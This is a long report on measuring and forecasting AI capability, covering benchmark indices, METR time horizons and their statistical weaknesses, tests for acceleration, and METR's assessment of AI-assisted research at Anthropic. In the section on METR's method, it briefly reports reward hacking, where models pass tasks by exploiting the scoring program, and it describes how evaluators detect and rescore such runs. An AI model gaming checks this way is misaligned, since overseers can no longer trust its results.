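| Kearns | 4,395 models, 19 tests | Number of parameters | Average correlation between tests | 0.64 | 0.48 |

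The general factor weakened in each case but did not disappear, so neither a steady trend over time nor size alone can fully explain it. How much it weakened is much less certain. The 95% interval for the drop in Zhu's study runs from −5 to +33 percentage points, and Krakauer had only 19 models. Kearns had thousands, but they came from a leaderboard that covers just 64 architectures, so many of them are closely related and not independent.

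Removing the effect of release date can still leave the effect of model size, because large and small models come out in the same month and the large ones usually score higher on every benchmark. Zhu removed both date and training compute for 58 models whose compute was known. The first factor's share fell by 9 points, compared with 16.5 when only date was removed. Zhu suggests that date and compute overlap, which would explain why removing compute as well adds little, but not why the drop became smaller. Chance is a likely reason for the smaller drop, since there were so few models.

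If general ability is what improved between older and newer models, these adjustments for date also subtract real progress in that ability. The adjusted results can show that the general factor is more than a time trend, but not how much of the trend was general ability.

Comparing many models of similar date, size and training data would be a better test. Krakauer analysed models from three separate periods, using four tests. The first component explained 92% of the variance among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% among seven from the next six months, and 64% among four later ones. Krakauer interprets the decline as growing specialisation. However, random scores for four models on four tests would typically give a first component of around 60%, so the 64% figure is almost no evidence of specialisation.

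Researchers could distinguish between the explanations more clearly by training copies of one model on different skills, then testing every copy on all of those skills. If the skills share an underlying ability, training on one should also raise scores on the others. Otherwise, most of the gains should be limited to the trained skill.

Burnham calls these possibilities the "deep" and "contingent" worlds. In the contingent world, models improve at everything because customers want many abilities and developers work on each. Benchmark scores look much the same in both worlds, but Burnham treats Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent one, since Anthropic's work on agents did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Epoch AI suggests looking for an unusual benchmark that has not leaked into training data and checking whether it follows the general component. But outsiders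 rarely know what a model saw in training, so they can't tell what is unusual for it.

A single index can summarise past progress accurately in either case, but the answer matters for forecasts. In the contingent case, the index's trend would continue only while developers kept funding improvements in each area, and the index would be little help in predicting skills that nobody was working on.

### Four axes, with people on the same scale

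The limits of a single axis are most obvious when people take the same tests as models. Graduates in science and technical subjects scored 98% on ARC-AGI's abstract puzzles. On GPQA Diamond, skilled people working outside their own field scored 22%, slightly worse than guessing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 55% on GPQA Diamond, but the ECI's curve for ARC-AGI implies that a model at its level would score only about 4% on the puzzles. On a single axis, whoever is more capable should have the higher expected score on every benchmark, so no position for these people can put them far above Claude on ARC-AGI and far below it on GPQA Diamond.

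In September 2026 a group of researchers extended the Bayesian version of the ECI to four axes and added nine human groups, from average people to committees of experts. Their multidimensional item response model gives each test-taker four abilities and each benchmark four loadings, which set how much each ability counts. To predict a score, the model multiplies each ability by its loading, adds the results and subtracts the benchmark's difficulty. The logistic curve then converts the total into a score between the guessing floor and 100%.

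Because the formula adds the abilities together, strength in one can make up for weakness in another. Take a benchmark with a difficulty of 0, no guessing floor and a loading of 1 on each of two skills. A test-taker with abilities of 2.9 and −2.2 has a total of 0.7 and an expected score of 67%. If the task needs both skills at once, 67% is far too high. A non-compensatory model would multiply a separate curve for each skill, giving 95% × 10%, or about 9%. The researchers tried this version, but the computation did not converge, so their use of the additive version is not evidence that skills offset each other.

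They named the axes after the benchmarks that depended most purely on each one:

- **Fluid intelligence:** abstract and visual puzzles, including ARC-AGI.
- **Scientific knowledge and reasoning:** GPQA, FrontierMath, and questions on biology and chemistry.
- **Agentic capabilities:** long tasks such as software repairs and freelance projects.
- **Legacy question-answering:** older tests, most of them close to saturation.

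Only 6% of the possible combinations of test-taker and benchmark had a score, which left about six scores per test-taker for estimating four abilities. With so little data, many sets of axes fitted equally well, and repeated runs arrived at two different ones. The researchers therefore added two assumptions. The first fixed the order of some human groups, so that experts, for example, are at least as good as skilled generalists on every axis. The second was a mild expectation that each new release in a model family improves on the last. With both assumptions, all ten runs found the same axes, but four runs still placed the human groups differently, mainly on the agentic axis.

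The four-axis model predicted left-out scores much better than the single-axis model. The log probability it gave those scores was about 1,000 higher, with a standard error of 33. The two added assumptions account for only about 107 of that difference, so most of the gain came from the extra axes.

This gain looks much larger than the one Zhu found, but neither the measures nor the data are comparable. The four-axis study included people and the puzzles they find easy, and a single axis is bound to get these wrong. It also treated each reasoning setting of a model as a separate test-taker. When one setting's score was left out, the same model's results at other settings could reveal its particular strengths, and four axes can use that information better than one. The result is strong evidence against putting people and models on one axis, but weaker evidence against using one axis for models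 alone.

The researchers forecast each axis by extrapolating the most recent year and a half of growth in its record score. They left out the legacy axis because no frontier model had been run on the tests that define it.

| Axis | Best models around 1 September 2026 | Forecast from the six agreeing runs |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | Probably above average people, below experts | Level with experts by spring 2027 and with top performers by mid-2028 |
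| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | Above every human group | Already passed |
| Agentic capabilities | About level with skilled generalists | Past committees of experts by mid-2027 |

The scientific result is less impressive than it sounds. Every model since 2023 with a well-estimated score on the scientific axis, including some that could do little useful research, ranked above every human group. The benchmarks reward recall across a whole field, and even people with doctorates in chemistry scored only 43% on one set of chemistry questions.

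The other forecasts depend on where the human groups are placed. In the four remaining runs, the best models were still below average people in fluid intelligence but would soon pass every human group on the agentic axis. The agentic dates are especially fragile because the data include only one clearly agentic human score, 72% for skilled generalists on a test of desktop tasks. The assumed order of the groups puts experts at or above that level but doesn't specify how far above.

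## Measuring capability by how long tasks take people

A score of 150 on the Epoch Capabilities Index shows how a model compares with others, but gives little idea of what work it can do. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests advanced AI models, measures capability in a more familiar unit, the working time of a skilled person. A model's 50% time horizon is the time skilled people take to complete tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Thomas Kwa and colleagues at METR introduced the measure in March 2025 and found that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

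*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes the method as item response theory with an outside anchor. METR ties a task's difficulty to how long it takes people, much as the Lexile Framework ties reading ability to an outside scale. METR therefore needs a human time for every task and can't simply add dozens of existing benchmarks, as Epoch AI does.

### From timed tasks to a time horizon

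METR's tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program scores each one. The original suite had 170 tasks. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), 97 of them came from HCAST. The rest came from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems, and from a set of very short software tasks.

METR first times people on the tasks. It hires professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average, gives them roughly the same instructions and tools as the AI, and asks them to work as fast as they can. A task typically gets about four attempts, and its human time is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. If one person finishes in 30 minutes, another takes two hours and a third gives up after three hours, the human time is √(30 × 120), or 60 minutes, because the third attempt doesn't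 count. Where too few people succeed, METR uses an expert's estimate or the time from a quality check. According to Nguyen and Fithian, this applies to 29% of the tasks in the suite METR adopted in 2026.

Next, METR connects the model to a scaffold, fixes any spurious failures on a small practice set, and runs the model on each task in the main set. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* specifies six independent runs per task, each with a limit on time and tokens. Reviewers then check the runs for reward hacking, in which a model passes by exploiting the scoring program instead of doing the work, and rescore any run where they find it.

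The third step is to fit a logistic curve for each model:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

Here p is the chance of success and t is the human time in minutes. α rises with the model's ability, and β sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. At p = 50% the left side is zero, so the 50% time horizon is 2^(α/β) minutes. At p = 80% the left side is 1.39, so the 80% horizon is shorter by a factor of 2^(1.39/β).

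A made-up model with α = 4.09 and β = 0.693 has a 50% horizon of 2^5.9, or about 60 minutes. With this β, each doubling of the task's length halves the odds of success, so the odds on a t-minute task are about 60/t. The model succeeds on 80% of 15-minute tasks, 50% of one-hour tasks, 20% of four-hour tasks and 11% of eight-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon is 15 minutes, a quarter of its 50% horizon.

Many tasks are similar to one another, so METR weights each one by 1/√n, where n is the number of tasks in its family. A family of nine counts as three tasks. To get a 95% confidence interval, METR redraws families, tasks and runs at random many times and repeats the fit each time.

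### What a two-hour horizon means

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model works on them. METR finds that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they often write a program in one go where a person would build it up in stages.

A model with a two-hour horizon is unreliable for two-hour jobs, since by definition it fails about half of them. The failures are unevenly spread across tasks. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes in the original suite. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had a 50% chance on every task, six runs would all have had the same result on only about 3% of tasks. Retrying therefore helps little on many of the tasks it fails.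 Nguyen and Fithian found a similar pattern across 26 models. A model's repeated runs at a task all had the same result in 83% of cases. That figure would be about 60% if METR's curve gave the true chance of success and the runs were independent.

A 99% horizon would be more useful to anyone who needs reliability, but METR doesn't publish one. Estimating it would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could ruin the estimate by lowering the highest success rate a model can reach.

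METR counts a task as long only if it can't be split into short, independent ones. An example is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each solve one.

The people METR times are new to each project, so its two-hour tasks resemble two hours of work by a new hire or freelancer. An employee who knows the code might need much less time. The tasks are also tidier than most work. METR rated them on sixteen kinds of "messiness"; the average task had 3.2 and none had more than eight. Agents did worse on the messier tasks. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields but very different horizons, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to span several orders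 of magnitude.

### How new tasks changed the trend

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53, bringing the total from 170 to 228. Some of the old tasks had confusing instructions, faulty scoring or easy opportunities for reward hacking. METR re-estimated the time horizons of 14 of the 33 models it had measured before.

| Model | Original horizon (minutes) | Revised horizon (minutes) | Change |
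|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

Most of the new estimates lie within the old confidence intervals, which were wide (GPT-5's ran from 68 to 281 minutes). The November version of GPT-4 is an exception, as its new estimate is below the old lower limit of 4.0 minutes. The trend became steeper because estimates fell for older models and rose for recent ones.

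| Models included | Original doubling time | Revised doubling time | Growth per year, original and revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 197 days | 3.6-fold, 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 4.6-fold, 6.9-fold |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 10-fold, 17-fold |

The first row hardly changed, partly because METR reused its old horizons for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 in the new trend. In the second row, the revised doubling time is within the original 95% interval of 129 to 211 days. But that interval allows for an entirely new set of tasks, and most of the tasks here were the same. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) counts 155 tasks in both versions and warns against treating them as independent replications. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty. It had no strict rule for which tasks to include, so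 the measured pace of progress depended partly on which HCAST tasks had passed its quality checks by January.

The revision also increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, which narrowed the intervals for the strongest models. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper limit fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times its estimated horizon. However, METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 long tasks, one fewer than before, and relied on estimates for the rest.

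At the same time, METR switched its testing software from its own Vivaria platform to Inspect, which the UK AI Security Institute develops. METR ran five models on the old tasks under both platforms to check whether the switch affected the results.

| Model | Horizon under Vivaria (minutes) | Horizon under Inspect (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 |
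| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 | 164 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 270 |

GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better under Vivaria, perhaps because its scaffold and prompts suited them. The differences nearly disappeared when METR ran three of the models on the new suite under both platforms. GPT-4o's estimate went from 6 minutes to 5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's from 56 to 57 and o3's from 116 to 119. METR concludes that the new tasks and random variation between runs account for most of the changes in its estimates. The test doesn't show whether a much better scaffold would help, since both platforms used fairly similar, general-purpose ones.

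### The longest tasks become too easy

By spring 2026 the revised suite was almost too easy to measure the best models. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12-hour figure literally. The suite had few tasks longer than 12 hours, and its many short tasks add almost no information because a model this strong passes nearly all of them.

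In May METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The next month, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks before the model's release and couldn't establish an upper limit on its capabilities. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that none of the public models METR had tested could solve.

Longer tasks are the obvious remedy, but timing four people on a 40-hour task takes 160 hours of skilled work, even if nobody drops out. Fewer people can finish such a task, and it is harder to find one that a newcomer could do without outside information and that a program could score.

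### METR's November 2026 update

METR published a new task suite and results on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) focuses on skills that matter for automating AI research. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the suite includes more open-ended work and tasks estimated to take people far longer than those in the old suite.

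*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. That is growth of about tenfold a year. The doubling time, about 110 days, falls between the revised January figures for models since 2023 (131 days) and since 2024 (89 days), so it doesn't show that progress has sped up since January. METR's original chart showed a doubling every seven months. Faisal and Newsroom America both write that it showed four months, which matches the January figure for models since 2023.

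Most of the human times in the new suite are estimates, as they already were for 26 of the 31 longest tasks in January. The suite therefore extends the scale to longer tasks without fixing this weakness. METR now also has a capability index, the MCI. Indices of this general kind can be built without human times, which makes them a useful complement as tasks get longer.

The models did much worse on tasks that call for judgment. In one, they had to design new AI evaluations. METR's staff scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In another, the models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than humans. There were signs of improvement on the design task, where METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" and the models of a year earlier "clearly below the bar". The bar was presumably somewhat lower than the standard a design would have to meet for METR to use it.

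One likely reason for the gap is how developers train models. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, works well in coding and mathematics because a program can check the result. It is much harder to apply to a choice between research directions, because nobody may know for months whether the choice was right. METR had seen the same weakness in June, when Mythos 5 chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information on an open-ended research task. OpenAI has also reported weaker results on work from its own employees than on METR's original tasks.

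There are too few judgment tasks to support a trend line. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such work to remain difficult to establish, because the tasks are hard to study and even harder to quantify. The 3.6-month doubling time therefore applies only to work that a program can check, and performance on judgment tasks may be improving faster or slower.

### Does difficulty rise steadily with human time?

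METR assumes in its logistic formula that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for an AI by the same amount. Going from 3 minutes to 30 should then add as much difficulty as going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at Berkeley, tested this using METR's results for 26 models on the 228 tasks.

They replaced human time in the formula with a latent difficulty:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = ability of the model − β × difficulty of the task

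difficulty of the task = f(log₂(t)) + effect of the task's family + remainder

The function f converts human time into difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian required only that f never falls as human time rises, and estimated its shape from the data. The other two terms allow some tasks to be harder or easier than their length suggests. Nguyen and Fithian also accounted for the similarity between repeated runs, so that a task with many runs doesn't get too much weight.

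The fitted curve is close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat from 2 to 30 minutes. Between those lengths, how long a task takes people is a poor predictor of how hard it is for an AI. A model that can just manage 3-minute tasks needs only a small improvement to manage 30-minute tasks, but a much larger improvement to get from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks.

To check that the bend was real, they split the 79 task families into five groups and predicted the results in each group from the other four. They compared these predictions with those from a version of METR's formula in which all models share the same β. The new method was more accurate on all twelve measures. Most of the gain came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, roughly the generation of GPT-4, and some of these models' new horizons fell outside METR's original 95% intervals. For the strongest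 models, the two methods gave nearly the same curves.

METR's trend mostly holds despite this problem. Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's ability without converting difficulty back into minutes. After rescaling, these estimates matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.996. Because METR's straight line doesn't follow the flat stretch, its chart is a good record of growing ability even where the figures in minutes are wrong. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth, and their method doesn't use release dates.

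They are more worried about extending the scale to longer tasks, because difficulty may not keep rising steadily beyond the 30 hours or so that the old suite covered. If week-long tasks were no harder than day-long ones, a small gain in ability would move a model's horizon from a day to a week, and the chart would show a huge jump. Human time can also be a poor guide to how hard a task is for models. On tasks about understanding videos, METR found only a weak relationship between how long people took and whether models succeeded.

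### Errors in the human times

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) examines METR's human times, which Nguyen and Fithian took as given. METR treats each time as exactly known, although it may be an estimate or come from a few attempts, and it ignores the people who failed.

When ErnestScribbler included the uncertainty in the human times, the confidence intervals for the models' horizons became 14% wider. Taking failed attempts into account raised the horizons by 28–47%, because a task that some people fail takes the average professional longer than the successful times suggest. METR believes there is also an error in the opposite direction, because its hired testers lack the background knowledge of someone who does similar work every day and so probably take longer. No one has measured this second error, so it is not known whether the two cancel out.

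An error shared by all of METR's human times could be much larger. People differ widely in how fast they work, and if the times were all too long or all too short by the typical spread between people, every horizon would change by a factor of 2.3. A two-hour horizon could be as short as 52 minutes or as long as 4.6 hours.

The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. This is because if all the human times are too short by a factor of 2.3, every horizon is too short by the same factor, and correcting them moves the line on a logarithmic chart up without changing its slope. The correction equals 1.2 doublings, or about four months of progress at the November rate. The trend is therefore better established than any estimate of how many hours of work a model can do.

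But an error that grows with task length would change the slope. Suppose METR's times for 5-minute tasks are accurate, but the typical professional would need 10 hours for the tasks it lists at 5 hours. Going from the shorter tasks to the longer ones would then take 6.9 doublings instead of 5.9, which would shorten the doubling time by 14%. This could happen if METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people. ErnestScribbler couldn't test for this and asked METR for the data.

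### A constant rate of failure

METR's logistic curve summarises how success falls with task length without explaining it. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, proposed an explanation in *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* in 2025. Suppose that a long task is a chain of steps and that one bad mistake ruins it. If the risk is the same for every minute of human time, the chance of finishing a two-hour task is the chance of surviving one hour multiplied by itself. This gives the same formula as radioactive decay:

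chance of success = 2^(−t / h)

Here h is the model's half-life, which is also its 50% time horizon. This number alone determines the model's success rate at every task length, so its 80% horizon is always 0.32 times its 50% horizon, its 90% horizon about a seventh and its 99% horizon about a seventieth. A model with a 50% horizon of one week (40 hours) would be 99% reliable only on tasks of up to about 35 minutes.

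The table compares Ord's curve with the made-up model from earlier. Both have a 50% horizon of one hour.

| Human time | METR's formula | Constant failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 94% | 95% |
| 15 minutes | 80% | 84% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% |
| 2 hours | 33% | 25% |
| 4 hours | 20% | 6% |
| 8 hours | 11% | 0.4% |

For tasks of up to an hour, the two curves are so close that telling them apart would require a great many tasks. They differ sharply on tasks much longer than the horizon. Ord found that a constant rate could explain the results in METR's original suite, but left open whether it applied elsewhere. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) compared the same two curves on a collection of mathematical programming problems. Both curves gave closely matching model rankings and horizons of a similar size, so the comparison didn't show which is right.

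GPT-5's results count against the simplest version of Ord's model. If GPT-5 had the same failure rate on every task, it would have had six successes or six failures in a row on hardly any of the tasks near its horizon. It did on about two-thirds of them, so its failure rate must vary from task to task.

That variation also makes the overall curve misleading about what happens within a task. Suppose a model has a half-life of 15 minutes on half of the tasks and 4 hours on the other half. It succeeds on 45% of one-hour tasks overall. Someone who assumed a single failure rate would expect it to succeed on 4% of four-hour tasks, but it actually succeeds on 25%, nearly all from the second group. The curve flattens even though the model's failure rate stays constant during each task. A model that became more reliable as it worked through a task could produce the same curve.

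Repeated runs of the same task can help separate these cases, but *Within-task hazards of AI agents* identifies five possible sources of bias in that approach. Runs may be correlated, some tasks may get more runs than others for reasons related to their difficulty, and the human times may be wrong. Researchers may also drop tasks because of their results, and the mix of tasks may change with length. Experiments that have a model carry out an exact number of steps avoid some of these problems, but to apply their results to METR's data, researchers would need to know how many steps correspond to an hour of human work.

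### Converting capability scores into hours

Ho and colleagues compared METR's time horizons with the capabilities they had estimated from ordinary benchmarks, and fitted this formula with an R² of 0.85:

time horizon in minutes = exp(3.69 × C − 4.58)

C is a model's capability on the original scale, where GPT-4 is at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65. The formula gives GPT-4 a horizon of 3.8 minutes, close to METR's revised estimates of 3.5 and 3.6. For GPT-5 it gives 181 minutes, between METR's original estimate of 138 and its revised estimate of 214.

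Each extra unit of C multiplies the horizon by 40, so an increase of 0.19 doubles it. The 0.84 units between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 equal 20 points on the ECI scale, so a doubling takes about 4.5 ECI points. Small changes in a capability score therefore become large changes in hours. GPT-6 Astra's initial ECI of 166 converts to 36 hours, and its November score of 169 converts to 57 hours.

METR's figure for Astra in November was about a working week, which lies between the two. The agreement is encouraging but partly luck, because Ho and colleagues fitted the formula when the longest measured horizons were under three hours, and METR's new figure comes from a different set of tasks.

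## Estimating the speed of progress

A capability index gives each model a score. To estimate the speed of progress, researchers plot the scores of the best models against their release dates and fit a line. To check whether progress has sped up, they test whether two lines with different slopes fit the points better than one. The choices researchers make in both steps can change the results considerably.

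### A line through the record-setters

Epoch AI keeps only the models that beat every earlier score and fits a straight line by least squares:

index = a + b × t, with b = Σ(t − t̄)(y − ȳ) / Σ(t − t̄)²

Here t is a model's release date in years, y is its score, and t̄ and ȳ are the averages. The slope b is the speed of progress in index points a year. Epoch fits one line to reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, and another to the earlier, non-reasoning kind. In data from 1 September 2026, the record among reasoning models had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models.

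The table shows some of the thirteen records behind the first line, then the two newer ones that Mantell and Stewart reported in November.

| Model | Release | ECI | Value of the line on that date |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.6 | 137.3 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 141.0 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | 150.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 153.1 | 154.1 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | 158.6 | 158.2 |
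| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 162.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | by early September 2026 | 169 | about 165 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 174 | 167.9 |

Fable 5.2 was about six points above the trend line, or five months ahead of schedule. Its score is at the very top of Epoch's 90% prediction range for a new record at that date, which ran from 164 to 174. Adding the last two models to the thirteen raises the slope from 14.2 to about 16 points a year. Mantell and Stewart mention the possibility that AI is speeding up AI research, but caution that Fable's score is "just one data point".

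Ho and colleagues had earlier estimated progress at 0.55 capability units a year, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 0.67. One of their units is about 24 ECI points, so this is about 13 points a year (11 to 16). At that rate, frontier models improve each year by the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. The ten best models of late 2025 were within about 0.2 units of each other, which is four or five months of progress.

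### Which models, and from when

The estimated slope depends on the start date, even within Epoch's thirteen models. The six from o1-mini to GPT-5 give a slope of 14.0 points a year, and the eight from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5 give 16.7. The difference could be a mild acceleration or noise, since most of the scores have a 90% interval about four to six points wide.

Noise also affects which models set records. GPT-5 Pro made the list by beating GPT-5 by 0.3 points, although its interval ran from 148.9 to 152.5. Models with lucky scores are more likely to set a record, and a record that is too high can keep a slightly better successor off the list.

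Release timing is another problem. Six of the thirteen records fall in the eleven months up to August 2025 and seven in the eight months from October, so the later period has more influence on the line. A company that starts releasing models more often can also appear to speed up only because its improvements reach the public sooner.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) dealt with this by preparing the data in four ways. The first used only record-setting models, and the second used the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The third used the best score available on each day, which stays flat between releases. The fourth drew a straight line from each record to the next so that frequent releases wouldn't look like fast progress. The main conclusions were the same each time.

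### Testing for a break

The simplest test for acceleration fits a line that can bend once:

index = a + b₁ × t before date τ, and a + b₁ × τ + b₂ × (t − τ) after it

The fit estimates the break date τ along with the two slopes, b₁ and b₂, and the ratio b₂ / b₁ measures the change in speed. Ho and colleagues found a break in April 2024, with a slope of 0.352 units a year before it and 0.689 after. Their overall figure of 0.55 combines the slower and faster periods.

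| Analysis | Date of the break | Points a year before | Points a year after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | April 2024 | 8.4 | 16.4 | 1.95 |
| Epoch AI, with data from December 2021 | April 2024 | 8 | 15 | 1.9 |
| Epoch AI, with data from 2023 | September 2024 | 6 | 14 | 2.2 |

The second row comes from an earlier analysis in which Epoch AI extended the index backwards and warned that scores from before 2023 are very uncertain. All three analyses use much the same benchmark data, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

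The dates differ partly because Epoch's newest analysis sorts the models into two groups and fits a separate line to each, rather than searching for a break in a single line. The two lines don't have to meet, and on 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models, the reasoning line was already 4.7 points above the other. A single bent line can't jump, so it has to start rising faster early to reach the reasoning models' higher scores. This may be why fitting one puts the break several months before those models existed.

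Ho and colleagues tested their method on simulated models whose capability grew steadily and then suddenly grew faster. They gave the models scores on benchmarks of steadily rising difficulty and measured how long the method took to detect the change. An acceleration counted as detected if the ratio of slopes passed a threshold. With moderate noise, they detected a doubling of speed within two to three months, and even a fourfold or eightfold acceleration took about as long. Noise had a much larger effect. Raising it from half the baseline level to four times that level made detection take about four times as long.

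They also simulated data with no acceleration. The method raised a false alarm in 38% of cases on average, ranging from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the data. If a real doubling happened in one period out of five and the method always caught it, 100 periods would produce 20 correct alarms and about 30 false ones. Searching for the best date makes false alarms more likely, because a short, noisy series usually has a point where the slope seems to change. The real break of 2024 had a ratio of 1.95, just below the method's threshold of 2, so it would not have counted under a strict reading.

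Epoch's April 2026 study used a more demanding test. A flexible curve always fits past data at least as well as a straight line, so Epoch judged each curve on data left out of the fit. It compared eight curves, from a single straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date. It fitted each curve to the early data, measured the curve's errors over the following six months, then added the next AI model to the data and repeated.

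Separate straight lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models fit the data best on three of four measures: the ECI, METR's time horizons on a logarithmic scale, and an index of mathematics benchmarks. Reasoning models showed a one-off jump and a trend two to three times as steep as that of non-reasoning models. Several curves that keep accelerating fit nearly as well, so the study is good evidence that progress sped up, but not that it then settled at a new constant speed.

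On the fourth measure, WeirdML V2 (machine-learning tasks with only five attempts and no outside tools), a single straight line fitted the data best. The data covered only about a year before reasoning models, so the test could have missed a break in the trend. But the three measures on which progress did accelerate concentrate on programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers and developers have trained their models hardest. The speed-up may therefore be smaller in other areas.

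### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Public benchmark scores arrive only when companies release models. Anthropic gave METR a much closer view for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks, from August to October. They interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment but received free use of Anthropic's models.

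METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true speedup were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. The AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, is the main published evidence and includes scores for unreleased models.

| METR's estimate from the AECI | Speed since October 2025 relative to the earlier period |
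|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range across other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers | 1.4 times |

The main estimate means that Anthropic made nearly two years of progress, at the old pace, in one year. The confidence interval is well above 1, the value for no change. But estimates from different methods go as low as 1.1, so the choice of method adds uncertainty that the interval doesn't include. METR suggests two possible reasons why the estimate for all developers is lower: Anthropic's earlier figures may have been understated, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

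Epoch's public scores allow a rough check. Anthropic's best score rose by 12.9 points a year between Claude 3 Opus (February 2024) and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025), then by 24.4 points a year up to Fable 5.2, which is 1.9 times as fast. The best score from any company rose by 14.8 points a year up to October 2025 and by 21.8 afterwards, which is 1.5 times as fast. Both ratios are close to METR's, but each rate depends on only two scores, and Fable 5.2's unusually high score raises both later rates. Anthropic was about three points behind the leader in autumn 2025 and well ahead in November 2026, so part of its gain came from catching up.

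METR guesses, with substantial uncertainty, that AI doing research accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. If the contributions add up, AI would be responsible for 0.72 of the extra 0.9, and Anthropic without it would be moving at about 1.2 times its old speed. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

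Readers can't check most of this because Anthropic, which had the right to remove non-public information, redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe which kinds of evidence were missing. It also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so the full version might not settle the question.

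Cotra (2026), who had no part in METR's assessment, suggests in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that doubling overall progress would require a much larger boost to researchers' work, perhaps tenfold, because progress also depends on computing power for experiments and training. Anthropic's staff informally report a boost of about twelvefold. The two figures are close, but people are poor judges of their own productivity, and Cotra calls the tenfold figure very uncertain.

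In *Grendel1209's Shortform*, Grendel1209 (2026) argues that data from OpenAI are evidence against AI having doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic. OpenAI's researchers used about ten times as many tokens in November as in July, but the number of experiments per researcher had almost levelled off. If AI had doubled Anthropic's pace, OpenAI should show a clear effect too, because its models are nearly equal. This argument assumes that the two companies use their models in similar ways. Researchers could also run the same number of experiments but choose better ones.

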